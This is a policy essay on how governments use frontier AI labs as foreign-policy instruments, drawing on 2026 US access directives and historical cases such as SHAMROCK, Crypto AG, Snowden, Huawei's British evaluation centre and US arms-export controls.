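# When frontier AI labs act as instruments of a government's foreign policy

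## What it means for an AI lab to serve foreign policy

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The leading US examples are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and China is the only other country with a comparable group. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, the two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, also come from these two countries. Almost every other country rents the technology over the internet from a foreign firm. That firm has a home state, the country whose law and government have the most power over it.

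A lab becomes an instrument of foreign policy when a government uses the lab's products, access decisions or public statements to influence other countries, whether or not the lab agrees. These labs have also made public promises about safety to the world at large. A conflict arises when a lab's home government wants something those promises rule out.

### What the labs have promised

The promises fall into four kinds. A frontier safety framework is a lab's written rules for which safeguards a model needs, based on the dangerous capabilities found in testing. For example, the framework may require tighter security before release if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A usage policy sets the rules for how customers may use a model, and the lab enforces it through contracts, monitoring and account closures.

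Outside testing means that an organisation other than the developer examines a model for dangerous abilities, usually before launch. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading labs have voluntarily let it test their models early (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

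Labs have also pledged to benefit all humanity. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs consistently framed their missions in universal terms. Such a pledge sets no threshold and prescribes no procedure, so outsiders will rarely see a lab clearly break it. It is also the labs' hardest promise to reconcile with a rule that treats users differently by nationality.

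### Compelled, willing and independent labs

William Norris, a political scientist who studies China, defines economic statecraft as "state manipulation of international economic activities for strategic purposes". In his doctoral thesis, *Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics* (Norris, 2010), he notes that ordinary commerce has side effects on security, and he reserves the word "statecraft" for cases where a government deliberately steers companies to produce them. By this definition, an American AI lab that sells subscriptions in Jakarta is only doing business, even though its sales may well extend American influence there. It becomes an instrument of foreign policy once the US government starts to shape who in Jakarta may subscribe and on what terms.

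Some labs serve a government's foreign policy because the law requires them to, while others volunteer because the contracts pay well or their leaders share the government's aims. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, uses the phrase "patriotic tech" for the closer relations between AI companies and governments in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were among the firms pursuing American defence contracts. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) object to treating states and AI firms as natural enemies, because governments support their firms with subsidies, scarce chips and help in foreign markets, and the firms in turn supply surveillance tools, military systems and bargaining power in trade.

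A lab can also conduct its own diplomacy. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that AI companies already make geopolitical decisions that people normally expect states to make. A lab acting this way is not an instrument of any government, though the government it deals with may doubt that.

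In practice, a lab's conduct often falls between these cases. A company that depends on its government for contracts and permission to release products may agree to a polite request that it would refuse from anyone else, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it volunteered.

### Five levers

The most direct way for a government to make a lab serve its foreign policy is a legal order. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic publicly disagreed but complied the same day by switching both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

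Licences are more flexible because officials who decide case by case can reward as well as refuse. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a 2025 American framework that sorted countries into tiers, and the exemptions Washington gave in June 2026 to "trusted partners", organisations approved to use a new model before the public. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

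A government can also act as a customer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states might reassure one another about powerful AI, cites the Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of US$200 million. A large buyer can ask for changes to the terms of use and threaten to buy elsewhere.

Through export promotion, a government helps a lab sell abroad. The US government now backs packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. *The U.S. Must Adopt an "AI Diplomacy Doctrine"* (2026), an opinion piece in The National Law Review, is unusually frank about the reasoning behind such schemes. It proposes that the State Department lead an effort to train other countries' engineers, judges and civil servants on American systems, which would tie those countries to American technology for decades.

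The last lever is the informal request. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them. A senior official's explanation, which Stan relays from Politico, was "Because they're American companies". The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times. A request of this kind needs no statute and may leave no public document, which leaves little for a company to contest in court or for a foreign government to read.

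### When a state can control its companies

A state can have leverage over a company and still fail to get it to act. Norris's book *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016), which grew from the same theory as his thesis, examines this problem. Firms carry out most international economic activity, so a state that wants to use trade or investment must work through them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the state) wants a job done, but the agent (the company) has its own aims and often knows more about the work.

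The state's control over a company depends on five conditions. Control is easiest when the company's goals already fit the state's, since the firm would then want to do what the government asks. The number of firms also matters. Officials cannot monitor hundreds of small firms, and a monopolist may be strong enough to refuse them, so Norris expects control to be greatest over a market of a few competitors, up to five or six. The state must also be united, because a company facing rival ministries can play one off against another. Control is also easier when the company reports directly to the state, through state ownership, state-appointed managers or state finance, and when the state has more money, experienced staff and knowledge of the business than the company does.

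Zhang reports in a review of the book that Norris treats market structure and state unity as the primary conditions and the other three as mediating.

The scheme gives a mixed forecast for the American labs. There are few of them, which favours the government. The government's unity is less certain, because the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House cyber office have all dealt with the labs in 2026, and the request about British testing lasted only weeks. The labs remain privately owned, though the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses what might drive a government to take over its labs. The government is behind the labs in resources. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, and adds that the labs understand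 their systems better than the regulators do.

By that reasoning, Washington should struggle to make a lab do anything the lab strongly opposes, yet Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. This is probably partly because a ban is much easier for a government to enforce than detailed direction of a lab's work. Officials can check that a model is off without understanding how it works, but they would need that understanding, which they lack, to steer a lab's research or the way it writes its safety rules.

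Norris adds that even a government with control over its firms will succeed only if its aim is in proportion to its economic means, the trade in question is large for the target country, and the target has no easy substitute. Even Beijing often lacks that control. A Cato Institute account of the book stresses how hard the Chinese government finds it to keep local officials in line with national ones, and how some firms made strategically important decisions with little direction from anyone.

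Norris meant the theory to apply to any state but tested it only on China. Verma (2016), in a *Book Review* for the London School of Economics, calls Norris's evidence of state control over China's largest oil company in Sudan circumstantial. He makes a similar complaint about a Chinese ban on fruit from a region of Taiwan that supported the pro-independence party. The party's vote there fell, but Norris could not establish that the ban was the reason. The five conditions are a useful checklist for examining a government's dealings with a lab, but they cannot prove that a particular decision came from the state.

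### Power at the hubs of a network

Norris explains a state's power over its own firms. Farrell and Newman's (2019) theory of "weaponized interdependence" is the standard account of a state's power over foreigners who depend on those firms. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

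Farrell and Newman argue that newcomers to a network tend to connect to whichever member already has the most connections, because the service is most useful there. Over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and everyone else finds them hard to avoid. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them in two ways. They can gather information from what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers could observe everyone else. They can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which is called the chokepoint effect.

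To do either, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to the purpose. Farrell and Newman test this on SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative whose messages tell banks to move money, served some 11,000 institutions by 2016. Together, the United States and its allies could read its traffic and shut countries out of the network. With the internet, Washington could require American companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for requiring them to cut other countries off.

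The June 2026 order filled that gap for AI models. A model that runs on the developer's servers is a hub in the relevant sense, since customers abroad reach it only through the company, and an export control directive proved enough to close it. Selective reopening then gives the home state something to trade. "Model access becomes an instrument of alignment diplomacy", in the words of *Sovereign by necessity?*

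The panopticon effect is less visible here, though the data for it exists. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for thirty days so that its staff can study attempts to defeat the safeguards. An intelligence agency might also want a month of foreign customers' requests held by a company under American jurisdiction. Nothing in the statement indicates that any agency has asked for them.

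The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to have several competing hubs and the imbalances between countries to shrink. Farrell and Newman reply that the big economic networks have in practice become more centralised, but they exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their theory. Whether the theory fits AI therefore depends on how easily other models can replace those a government withholds. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can keep running it whatever Washington decides. If such models stay close to the frontier, a cut-off does less harm. But *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that a cut-off could deprive a country of the best models for defending its networks while its attackers keep tools nearly as good.

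### Four ways a promise can change

Government pressure can undermine a lab's safety commitment with or without an open breach. Suppose a lab's usage policy forbids mass surveillance, and its home government wants to use the lab's model to screen foreigners' messages. The lab could drop the ban, add an exception for approved agencies, or keep the wording and decide that screening foreigners does not count as "mass surveillance". The government could also override the ban by ordering or pressuring the lab to allow the screening, even though the policy is unchanged and everyone agrees that it forbids this use.

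A rewrite of the policy is the easiest of these to detect, because anyone with dated copies can compare them. An exception may be written into the policy itself or into a contract with one customer. If it is in a contract, the proof has to come from the contract, a court filing or someone who has read the contract. To show reinterpretation, an investigator needs either two similar cases that the lab decided differently under the same wording or internal guidance that redefines a term. To show an override, an investigator needs evidence of conduct that contradicts the policy and some trace of the government's part in it, such as a directive, an official's confirmation or the account of an outside body that lost its access.

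None of this proves why the lab acted. Companies also loosen their rules to win customers or keep up with competitors, and a change made a month after a government demand may have been under way for a year. Verma's objection about the Taiwanese fruit applies here too. The evidence would be stronger if the lab named the government as its reason, if a draft from before the demand differed from the final text, or if the lab restored a promise once the pressure stopped.

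It also matters whether the lab had made a promise. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, who had examined Fable 5 before its launch. This was a real loss for Britain, but the testing had always been voluntary. A lab that ends a voluntary practice overrides a commitment only if it had promised to continue the practice.

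## Telephone, cipher and network companies that served states, 1945–2020

Anyone who sends a telegram, buys a cipher machine or installs a foreign supplier's network equipment has to trust the company behind it, and can rarely see what that company does for its own government. Four unusually well-documented cases between 1945 and 2020 show what can happen to that trust. It took thirty years for the customers in the earliest case to learn what had happened.

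### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American military censors had access to every international telegram and passed copies of foreign traffic to military intelligence. Wartime censorship laws allowed this, but the practice was due to end with the war, so in August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep handing over foreign governments' messages. The resulting programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, ran until May 1975. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, took it over in 1952.

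Most of what outsiders know about Operation SHAMROCK comes from the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report from the Senate inquiry that Frank Church led in 1975 and 1976. The telegraph companies' customers had good reason to expect confidentiality, because Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled an interstate or foreign message to reveal its contents. The companies' own lawyers all advised them not to take part.

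The Army won over the three companies in about three days. An ITT official refused outright. A Western Union vice-president then agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal, and the Army's men went back to ITT to suggest that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president gave in that day, on the same condition as Western Union. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first. This fits well with Norris's theory that a state controls companies most easily when a market has only a few competitors. The Army had to persuade only three companies, and it used Western Union's consent to get ITT's.

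The companies began supplying copies of telegrams within weeks, although the Church Committee found no record that Attorney General Tom Clark ever gave the assurance they wanted. In December 1947 the Defense Secretary, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that he spoke for President Truman, that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not face prosecution. He warned that he could not bind his successors. The following year his office tried to legalise the programme by amending section 605. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but not unanimously, and the Defense Department dropped it to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked for them again.

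RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over virtually all their international traffic, while Western Union International supplied only certain foreign messages. The NSA estimated that its analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years. At first, the agency's staff sorted paper tape and microfilm by hand, looking for the codes that marked foreign governments' messages, and the volume made it impractical to select telegrams by content. RCA then began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search it electronically for telegrams to, from or about anyone on its "watch list". From 1967 the list included Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. Snider (1999), in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, counts 600 American citizens on it in 1973.

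The companies had agreed to help the government read foreign governments' telegrams, but the same deliveries now let it read their American customers' telegrams. The NSA never told the companies about the change, and they never asked, although they had worried about the law from the beginning and knew that the tapes contained their customers' private messages.

Secrecy inside the companies made questions less likely. Only a few people in each firm knew of the arrangement, nobody could later find a written agreement, and RCA's staff in Washington believed they were supplying the FBI. In 1968 a Western Union vice-president came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. When a colleague questioned the courier who collected the film, the courier said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement.

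The Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, ended the programme on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the programme no longer produced much of value and that the risk of exposure had grown. In November, Church read a report on it, including the companies' names, into the public record over President Ford's objections. The companies said they had acted out of patriotism and had received nothing in return, and the NSA agreed. But Senator Gary Hart told the Church Committee (1975) that the companies had betrayed paying customers who had a right to expect confidentiality.

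Snider, the committee lawyer who investigated SHAMROCK, had recommended keeping the companies' names secret because he feared that exposure would bring lawsuits and make other companies refuse to help American intelligence. A group of people who said the programme had violated their rights did sue within weeks of a hostile House hearing in 1976, but companies went on cooperating. Snider, who was the CIA's Inspector General when he wrote his memoir, recalls that lawyers became more involved and that responsible officials began signing written agreements.

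The investigation also shows how late evidence of such arrangements can appear. In 1975 the NSA assured the committee that it had examined all its SHAMROCK documents, and the committee publicly dated the government's approach to the companies to 1947. In March 1976, just before the final report went to press, the agency produced a file that a junior employee had been holding, which moved the date back to 1945. Nine more documents were found in the National Archives a month later. Even with access to sworn witnesses, the Senate inquiry had misdated the programme's origin, and an ordinary customer in the 1950s would have had no evidence of the programme at all.

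### Crypto AG

The telegraph companies were private businesses that gave in to a request, but Crypto AG, which made cipher machines in the Swiss town of Zug, was owned by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. They secretly bought it in 1970, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*, which draws on a classified CIA history. Governments bought the company's machines to keep their messages secret, and its owners altered the machines so that the two agencies could read those messages.

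A cipher machine of this kind combines a message with a stream of apparently random characters, which it generates from a secret key. The recipient's machine uses the same key to produce the same stream and remove it. An eavesdropper without the key should have to try too many possibilities to be practical. But a designer can hide a pattern in a stream that still looks random, so that someone who knows the pattern has far fewer possibilities to try. The machine appears to work, because the buyer chooses the keys and sees messages go out as gibberish and become readable again at the other end. To find the weakness, the buyer would have to analyse the mathematics of the design, and a government with the experts to do that well had less reason to buy its machines from a Swiss company.

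Crypto AG supplied about 120 countries from the end of the Second World War to the start of the 21st century, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several South American states. That figure includes customers from before 1970, and it does not show that all of them received weakened machines. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* gives the number as "hundreds of countries", which cannot be right because there are only about two hundred countries in the world.

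Some of Crypto's customers had reason to be suspicious long before there was proof. Iran arrested a Crypto representative in 1992 and held him for several months, and the BND allegedly paid a million dollars for his release. According to the broadcaster DW, the German intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom told the Associated Press that the incident was one reason the BND left the operation a year later. People in the field had suggested for some time that Western agencies were involved. Yet the company stayed in business until its liquidation in 2018, so the rumours and the arrest evidently did not drive all its customers away, perhaps because a government that distrusted Swiss machines still had to buy from another supplier or build its own.

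Journalists exposed the Crypto AG operation in February 2020, and the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation reported on it that November. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who was behind the company and had used this knowledge to read foreign communications itself, but it failed to tell the responsible minister. The delegation's report, GPDel (2020), also criticises the service's handling of the affair in 2019. Its director had ordered an internal review before he learned of the journalists' research, but he did not use the extra time to investigate the service's past relationship with the company and the Americans. Instead, the service played down the importance of the case.

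By then customers could no longer punish Crypto AG, so the consequences fell on its successor. Andreas Linde, a Swedish businessman, had bought the international business and said he knew nothing of the CIA's ownership at the time. According to *The CIA bought Crypto AG, a seller of cryptographic devices*, a post on the technology blog Linux Adictos, export controls that the Swiss authorities imposed after the disclosures threatened his company's survival.

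### What the Snowden disclosures cost

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained the emails, chats and files of foreign users from large American internet companies. The companies told their customers that the government had no direct access to their servers and that they handed over data only when the law required it. Even if this was true, it was not very reassuring to customers abroad, because American law gave foreigners outside the country much less protection from these demands than it gave Americans.

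Analysts quickly tried to estimate the lost business. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that advocates pro-innovation policies, predicted that American cloud-computing companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue by 2016. Its analyst Daniel Castro argued that foreign customers were weighing whether to keep their data with American firms and that foreign rivals would exploit their doubts (ITIF, 2013). In *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, James Staten of the research company Forrester put the possible loss at up to $180 billion, a quarter of IT service providers' revenue.

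The two forecasts differ by a factor of five partly because they count different losses. Castro considered only how companies outside the United States would react, and for his upper figure he assumed that American providers would lose a fifth of the foreign market, as Forrester noted. Staten included other losses as well. He said his figure would hold only if customers' worries about government spying outweighed the benefits they saw in the cloud.

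Most customers apparently did not leave American providers after Snowden's disclosures. Amazon's cloud division, the largest of those providers, reported sales of about $3.1 billion in 2013 and about $12.2 billion in 2016. These figures rule out a general flight from American suppliers, but not a loss of a few billion dollars, since sales might have grown even faster without Snowden. ITIF nevertheless raised its estimate in June 2015, again without measuring actual losses, and said the damage would "likely far exceed" $35 billion (Fortune, 2015).

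The German government was one customer that did leave. The first Snowden document published was a secret court order requiring the American telephone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records. Verizon also ran network services for German government departments. In June 2014 the Interior Ministry in Berlin announced that it would end the contract by 2015 and move the work to Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state owns a large share. A ministry spokesman said one reason was indications that Verizon had legal obligations to the NSA. Verizon's German subsidiary replied that it was a German company and obeyed German law.

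The ministry objected to the US government's power over Verizon, which a supplier can do very little about. It did not accuse the company of passing on German government traffic. Private customers could accept the same risk because they had less to hide from American intelligence and benefited more from cheap computing.

### Huawei's assurances and China's intelligence law

Britain, a close American ally, was worried about Huawei, a Chinese company that is one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment. Huawei had supplied British networks since the early 2000s.

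China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 can compel Chinese firms to "support, co-operate with, and collaborate in national intelligence work", as quoted by the security consultancy Cydea. This duty applies regardless of what a company makes or where it sells it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded from this in its advice to telephone companies that Beijing could order Huawei to act in a way that harms the UK (NCSC, 2020).

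Huawei's chief executive replied that he would "definitely" refuse if Beijing wanted customers' data, according to a January 2019 CNBC report cited in minutes published by Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that follows the British Parliament. In April 2019 the company's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, also said British inspectors had confirmed that Huawei's products contained no backdoors, meaning hidden ways in for an outsider. In the same statement (Huawei, 2019), the company added that authorities were welcome to review the source code, which it said made its security verifiable.

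No inspector could check the promise to disobey in the future, but Britain had spent more than eight years building an institution to check the claim about backdoors in existing equipment.

### Inside the British evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an unusual arrangement between the company and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, on a budget that the company and the centre agreed each year, but the centre's staff looked for faults in Huawei's products on behalf of the British state.

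Several safeguards were meant to keep the centre's staff independent of Huawei. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) counts 38 staff at the end of 2018. All needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort during vetting, which typically took six months, and one who failed it that year had to leave. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as his deputy, and GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. The government also paid for a yearly audit of the centre's independence. In the audit for 2018, Ernst & Young found only one minor weakness, that Huawei sometimes responded late to requests for equipment and code. The centre's severe technical findings are perhaps better evidence of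 its independence than the audit, since an inspector controlled by Huawei would be unlikely to have published them.

In 2018 the centre completed evaluations of 39 products, up from 27 the year before, and of three larger systems. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Its staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and design weaknesses to British operators that year.

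The evaluators in Banbury also had to solve a problem that affects any inspection of software. They read source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, but the networks ran binaries, which a build process produces from source code. Reading the source protects a network only if that source produced the binary the network runs. To check this, an evaluator can rebuild the product from the source and compare the result with what the company has shipped, which the board calls testing for "binary equivalence".

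Huawei supplied four products for this test. The evaluators could not establish on any useful scale that the code they examined matched the code in use, because Huawei's way of building software was too disorderly. Some of its tools gave different results from the same input, and many were so old that their makers no longer supported them. The computers it used to build its products contained files left over from earlier jobs. The evaluators managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version. The board concluded that it could not be confident that the code examined in Banbury was the code running in British networks.

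### Why the board gave only limited assurance

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The board lowered this to "limited assurance" in 2018 and kept it at that level in 2019, because Huawei had made no material progress on the faults the board had already reported.

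The evaluators compared two versions of the software in a 4G base station, expecting the newer one to be better, and in some respects it was. The older software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security component, in four versions, while the newer software had only six copies in two versions. But the newer software still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's own rules banned certain memory-handling functions that could let an attacker overwrite data. Yet on a circuit board exposed to public traffic, about 11 per cent of the direct calls to one family of copying functions and about 22 per cent of those to another used the unsafe variants.

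Some of the source code also gave safe-sounding names to unsafe functions. A programmer or auditor reading it would see the approved name while the equipment ran the unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

It asked for a plan to repair this one product by October 2018, and received a document that mostly described how Huawei's processes were supposed to work. There was no substantial improvement after four more weeks. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The board welcomed the money but called it an initial budget for activities the company had yet to specify, and recalled that similar commitments since 2012 had led to no discernible improvement.

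The HCSEC Oversight Board also recorded the National Cyber Security Centre's view that the defects did not result from Chinese state interference. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted this statement prominently, and Guo Ping went further, claiming that the report confirmed there were no backdoors. But the statement concerned only the origin of the defects that the evaluators had found. It did not cover code they had not seen, and the same report explains at length why nobody could match the code they had seen to the code in use. Even accidental defects were a security risk, since a foreign intelligence service could exploit them as readily as deliberate ones, without Huawei's help.

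The British authorities took these findings as evidence that the system worked. They knew the weaknesses of Huawei equipment in detail, operators could plan around them, and in an emergency the National Cyber Security Centre could tell Huawei how to repair the equipment it had installed. The board could not say that the weaknesses of new products could be managed in this way.

### How American chip rules led to removal

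In January 2020 Britain still planned to let operators use Huawei equipment, within limits. The National Cyber Security Centre advised operators to exclude "high risk vendors" from the core of their networks, which handles the most sensitive functions, and from certain sites important to national security. Elsewhere in the new 5G and full-fibre networks, it advised them to limit these vendors to 35 per cent of each type of equipment. An operator could use a high-risk vendor only under a plan that the agency designed and oversaw. Only Huawei had such a plan, and the evaluation centre in Banbury was a fundamental part of it.

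The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American technology. This did less damage than it might have, partly because foreign-made products were generally exempt if no more than a quarter of their content was American. Huawei had also stockpiled parts and could replace many American chips with designs from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon. British officials examined the first modified products and thought they could manage the risk.

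On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign production of Huawei's chips. Under the new rule, a factory anywhere in the world needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips of Huawei's own design if it made them with controlled American technology or equipment. The amount of American technology no longer mattered. Chip factories almost everywhere relied on some, so Huawei stood to lose the processors it had built its products around.

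The NCSC considered Huawei's options. The company could break American law, but it said it would not, and Britain would not accept it. It could redesign its products around other companies' general-purpose chips, but that would be difficult given its poor engineering record, and Washington could obstruct the work by changing the rule again. Or it could try to make chips without American tools, which would normally take decades. The agency thought Washington was unlikely to relent. Any new equipment would come from hurried redesigns or from tools that nobody outside the company had tested, and the small team in Banbury would have to examine those tools as well as the products.

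The rule also affected the testing directly, because the evaluation centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US Entity List. Sending equipment, designs or binaries to the centre for inspection could therefore count as a forbidden transfer to Huawei. The agency concluded that its plan for managing Huawei was not viable while this legal doubt lasted. It began working with the company to move the centre into a separate legal entity. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), the centre belonged to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, whose indirect parent was still Huawei.

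On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced that British operators must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its *Factsheet 5* attributes the decision to the American rule, after which officials were no longer confident they could guarantee the security of future Huawei equipment. Its *Draft Designated Vendor Direction* would have forbidden operators to use most Huawei equipment whose manufacture or supply chain had changed because of the rule.

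American officials had been pressing London to exclude Huawei for some time, so Britain had both technical and diplomatic reasons to do so. The published documents do not show how much each influenced the decision. But China's 2017 intelligence law cannot explain the timing, because British officials already knew about it in January 2020, when they were still prepared to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of a 5G access network.

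### What testing could not settle

Even if the evaluators had found no flaws in the software and matched every binary to its source, a Chinese government order could still have put Britain at risk. An inspection covers one version of a product, but network equipment receives updates for years afterwards, and an order from Beijing would go to the people who write and send them. Inspecting the code can't show whether those people would obey, which depends on Chinese law and the consequences of refusing.

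The evaluators never claimed otherwise. IT World Canada noted that a later report by the oversight board did not address the allegation that China's government could put pressure on Huawei. The chief executive's promise to refuse could not settle that question. Outsiders would learn whether he meant it only after the government gave an order, and they might never learn of the order. He also could not bind future chief executives, just as Forrestal could not bind future Defense Secretaries.

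For the same reason, the NCSC's criteria for identifying a high-risk vendor include several that no laboratory can measure: how much influence the vendor's home state has over it, formally or informally; whether that state has the means to carry out cyberattacks; and whether its security laws could require conduct that conflicts with British law. The agency's main answer to these risks was to restrict where Huawei equipment could be used and how much of it a network could contain, which limits the harm a hostile order could do.

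Inspection remained useful for finding flaws that any attacker could exploit. It also gave inspectors a known version to compare with the next one, though they needed access to the next one too. The UK AI Security Institute likewise depends on continued access when it examines an American model, and the company can change a model on its own servers without sending customers anything to inspect.

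## Arms, satellite and cloud suppliers under government control, 1976–2025

Britain worried that Beijing might secretly order Huawei to act against its customers. Buyers of American weapons know from the start that American law gives the US government control over the sale and some control over the weapons afterwards. Government control is less clear to customers of satellite, internet and email companies, as Ukraine and the International Criminal Court discovered between 2022 and 2025.

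### How Washington controls arms sales

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, a foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways. In a foreign military sale, it signs a contract with the US government, which usually orders the weapons from a manufacturer. In a direct commercial sale, it buys from the manufacturer, which needs an export licence from the State Department. According to the website Legis1, the licence review covers American policy towards the buyer, the security of the technology and the identity of the final user. A manufacturer can decline to sell, but it cannot sell without the government's approval.

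The Act also sets conditions on how buyers use the weapons and whether they may pass them to anyone else. American officials check compliance through two programmes, Golden Sentry for weapons the government sold and Blue Lantern for those that companies sold under licence. For the most sensitive weapons, Golden Sentry staff visit foreign bases and count the items by serial number.

A buyer of American weapons needs American consent to resell them or give them away, and getting it can take time even when the countries involved are on the same side. Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025* describes a Norwegian transfer of equipment to Ukraine that had to wait for a 30-day review in Congress.

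### A $20 million missile sale

Suppose an American manufacturer agrees to sell Indonesia $20 million of missiles. The missiles count as "major defense equipment", a legal category for weapons that cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce in total. For most countries, the government must notify Congress of any sale in this category worth $14 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026).

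After the company applies for its licence, the State Department informally tells the foreign affairs committees of both chambers about the sale, 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. A member with serious concerns can then place a hold. The department usually addresses those concerns before going ahead, though the law doesn't require it to. After the formal notice, it must wait another 30 days before issuing the licence. Congressional review therefore takes 50 to 70 days even if nobody objects. If Indonesia later wanted to give the missiles to the Philippines, Congress would get another 30 days' notice.

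If Portugal bought the same missiles, Congress would get no advance notice, because the threshold is $25 million for NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. The notice period for these countries is 15 days. The manufacturer would still need a licence. Congress would also get no notice if Indonesia spent its $20 million on ordinary military trucks, because the threshold for less important equipment is $50 million, or $100 million for NATO members and the other five countries.

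Small sales can add up. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites a State Department inspector general's finding that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates received more than 4,211 below-threshold transfers between 2017 and 2020, worth about $11 billion. In *Amendment to H.R. 5300* (2025), the Montana congressman Ryan Zinke proposed raising the threshold from $14 million to $30 million, which would exempt the Indonesian sale. The $14 million threshold was still in force in March 2026.

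Congress can forbid a sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and no such resolution has ever stopped a sale. The closest attempt was in 1986, when both chambers voted against missiles for Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the most controversial missiles from the package, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. A president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The Trump administration did this in 2019 for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Congressional Research Service lists further emergency declarations for Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait in March 2026. Congress can therefore delay or reshape a sale, but the president mainly decides whether it goes ahead.

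### Turkey and the F-35

The United States used this control against Turkey, which was both a customer for the F-35, the stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds with suppliers in several countries, and a maker of its parts. In 2019 the United States, with the support of other partners, expelled Turkey from the programme, mainly because it had bought S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. Washington blocked delivery of aircraft and parts that Turkey had paid for, and Turkish companies lost their place in the supply chain, as TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* recounts.

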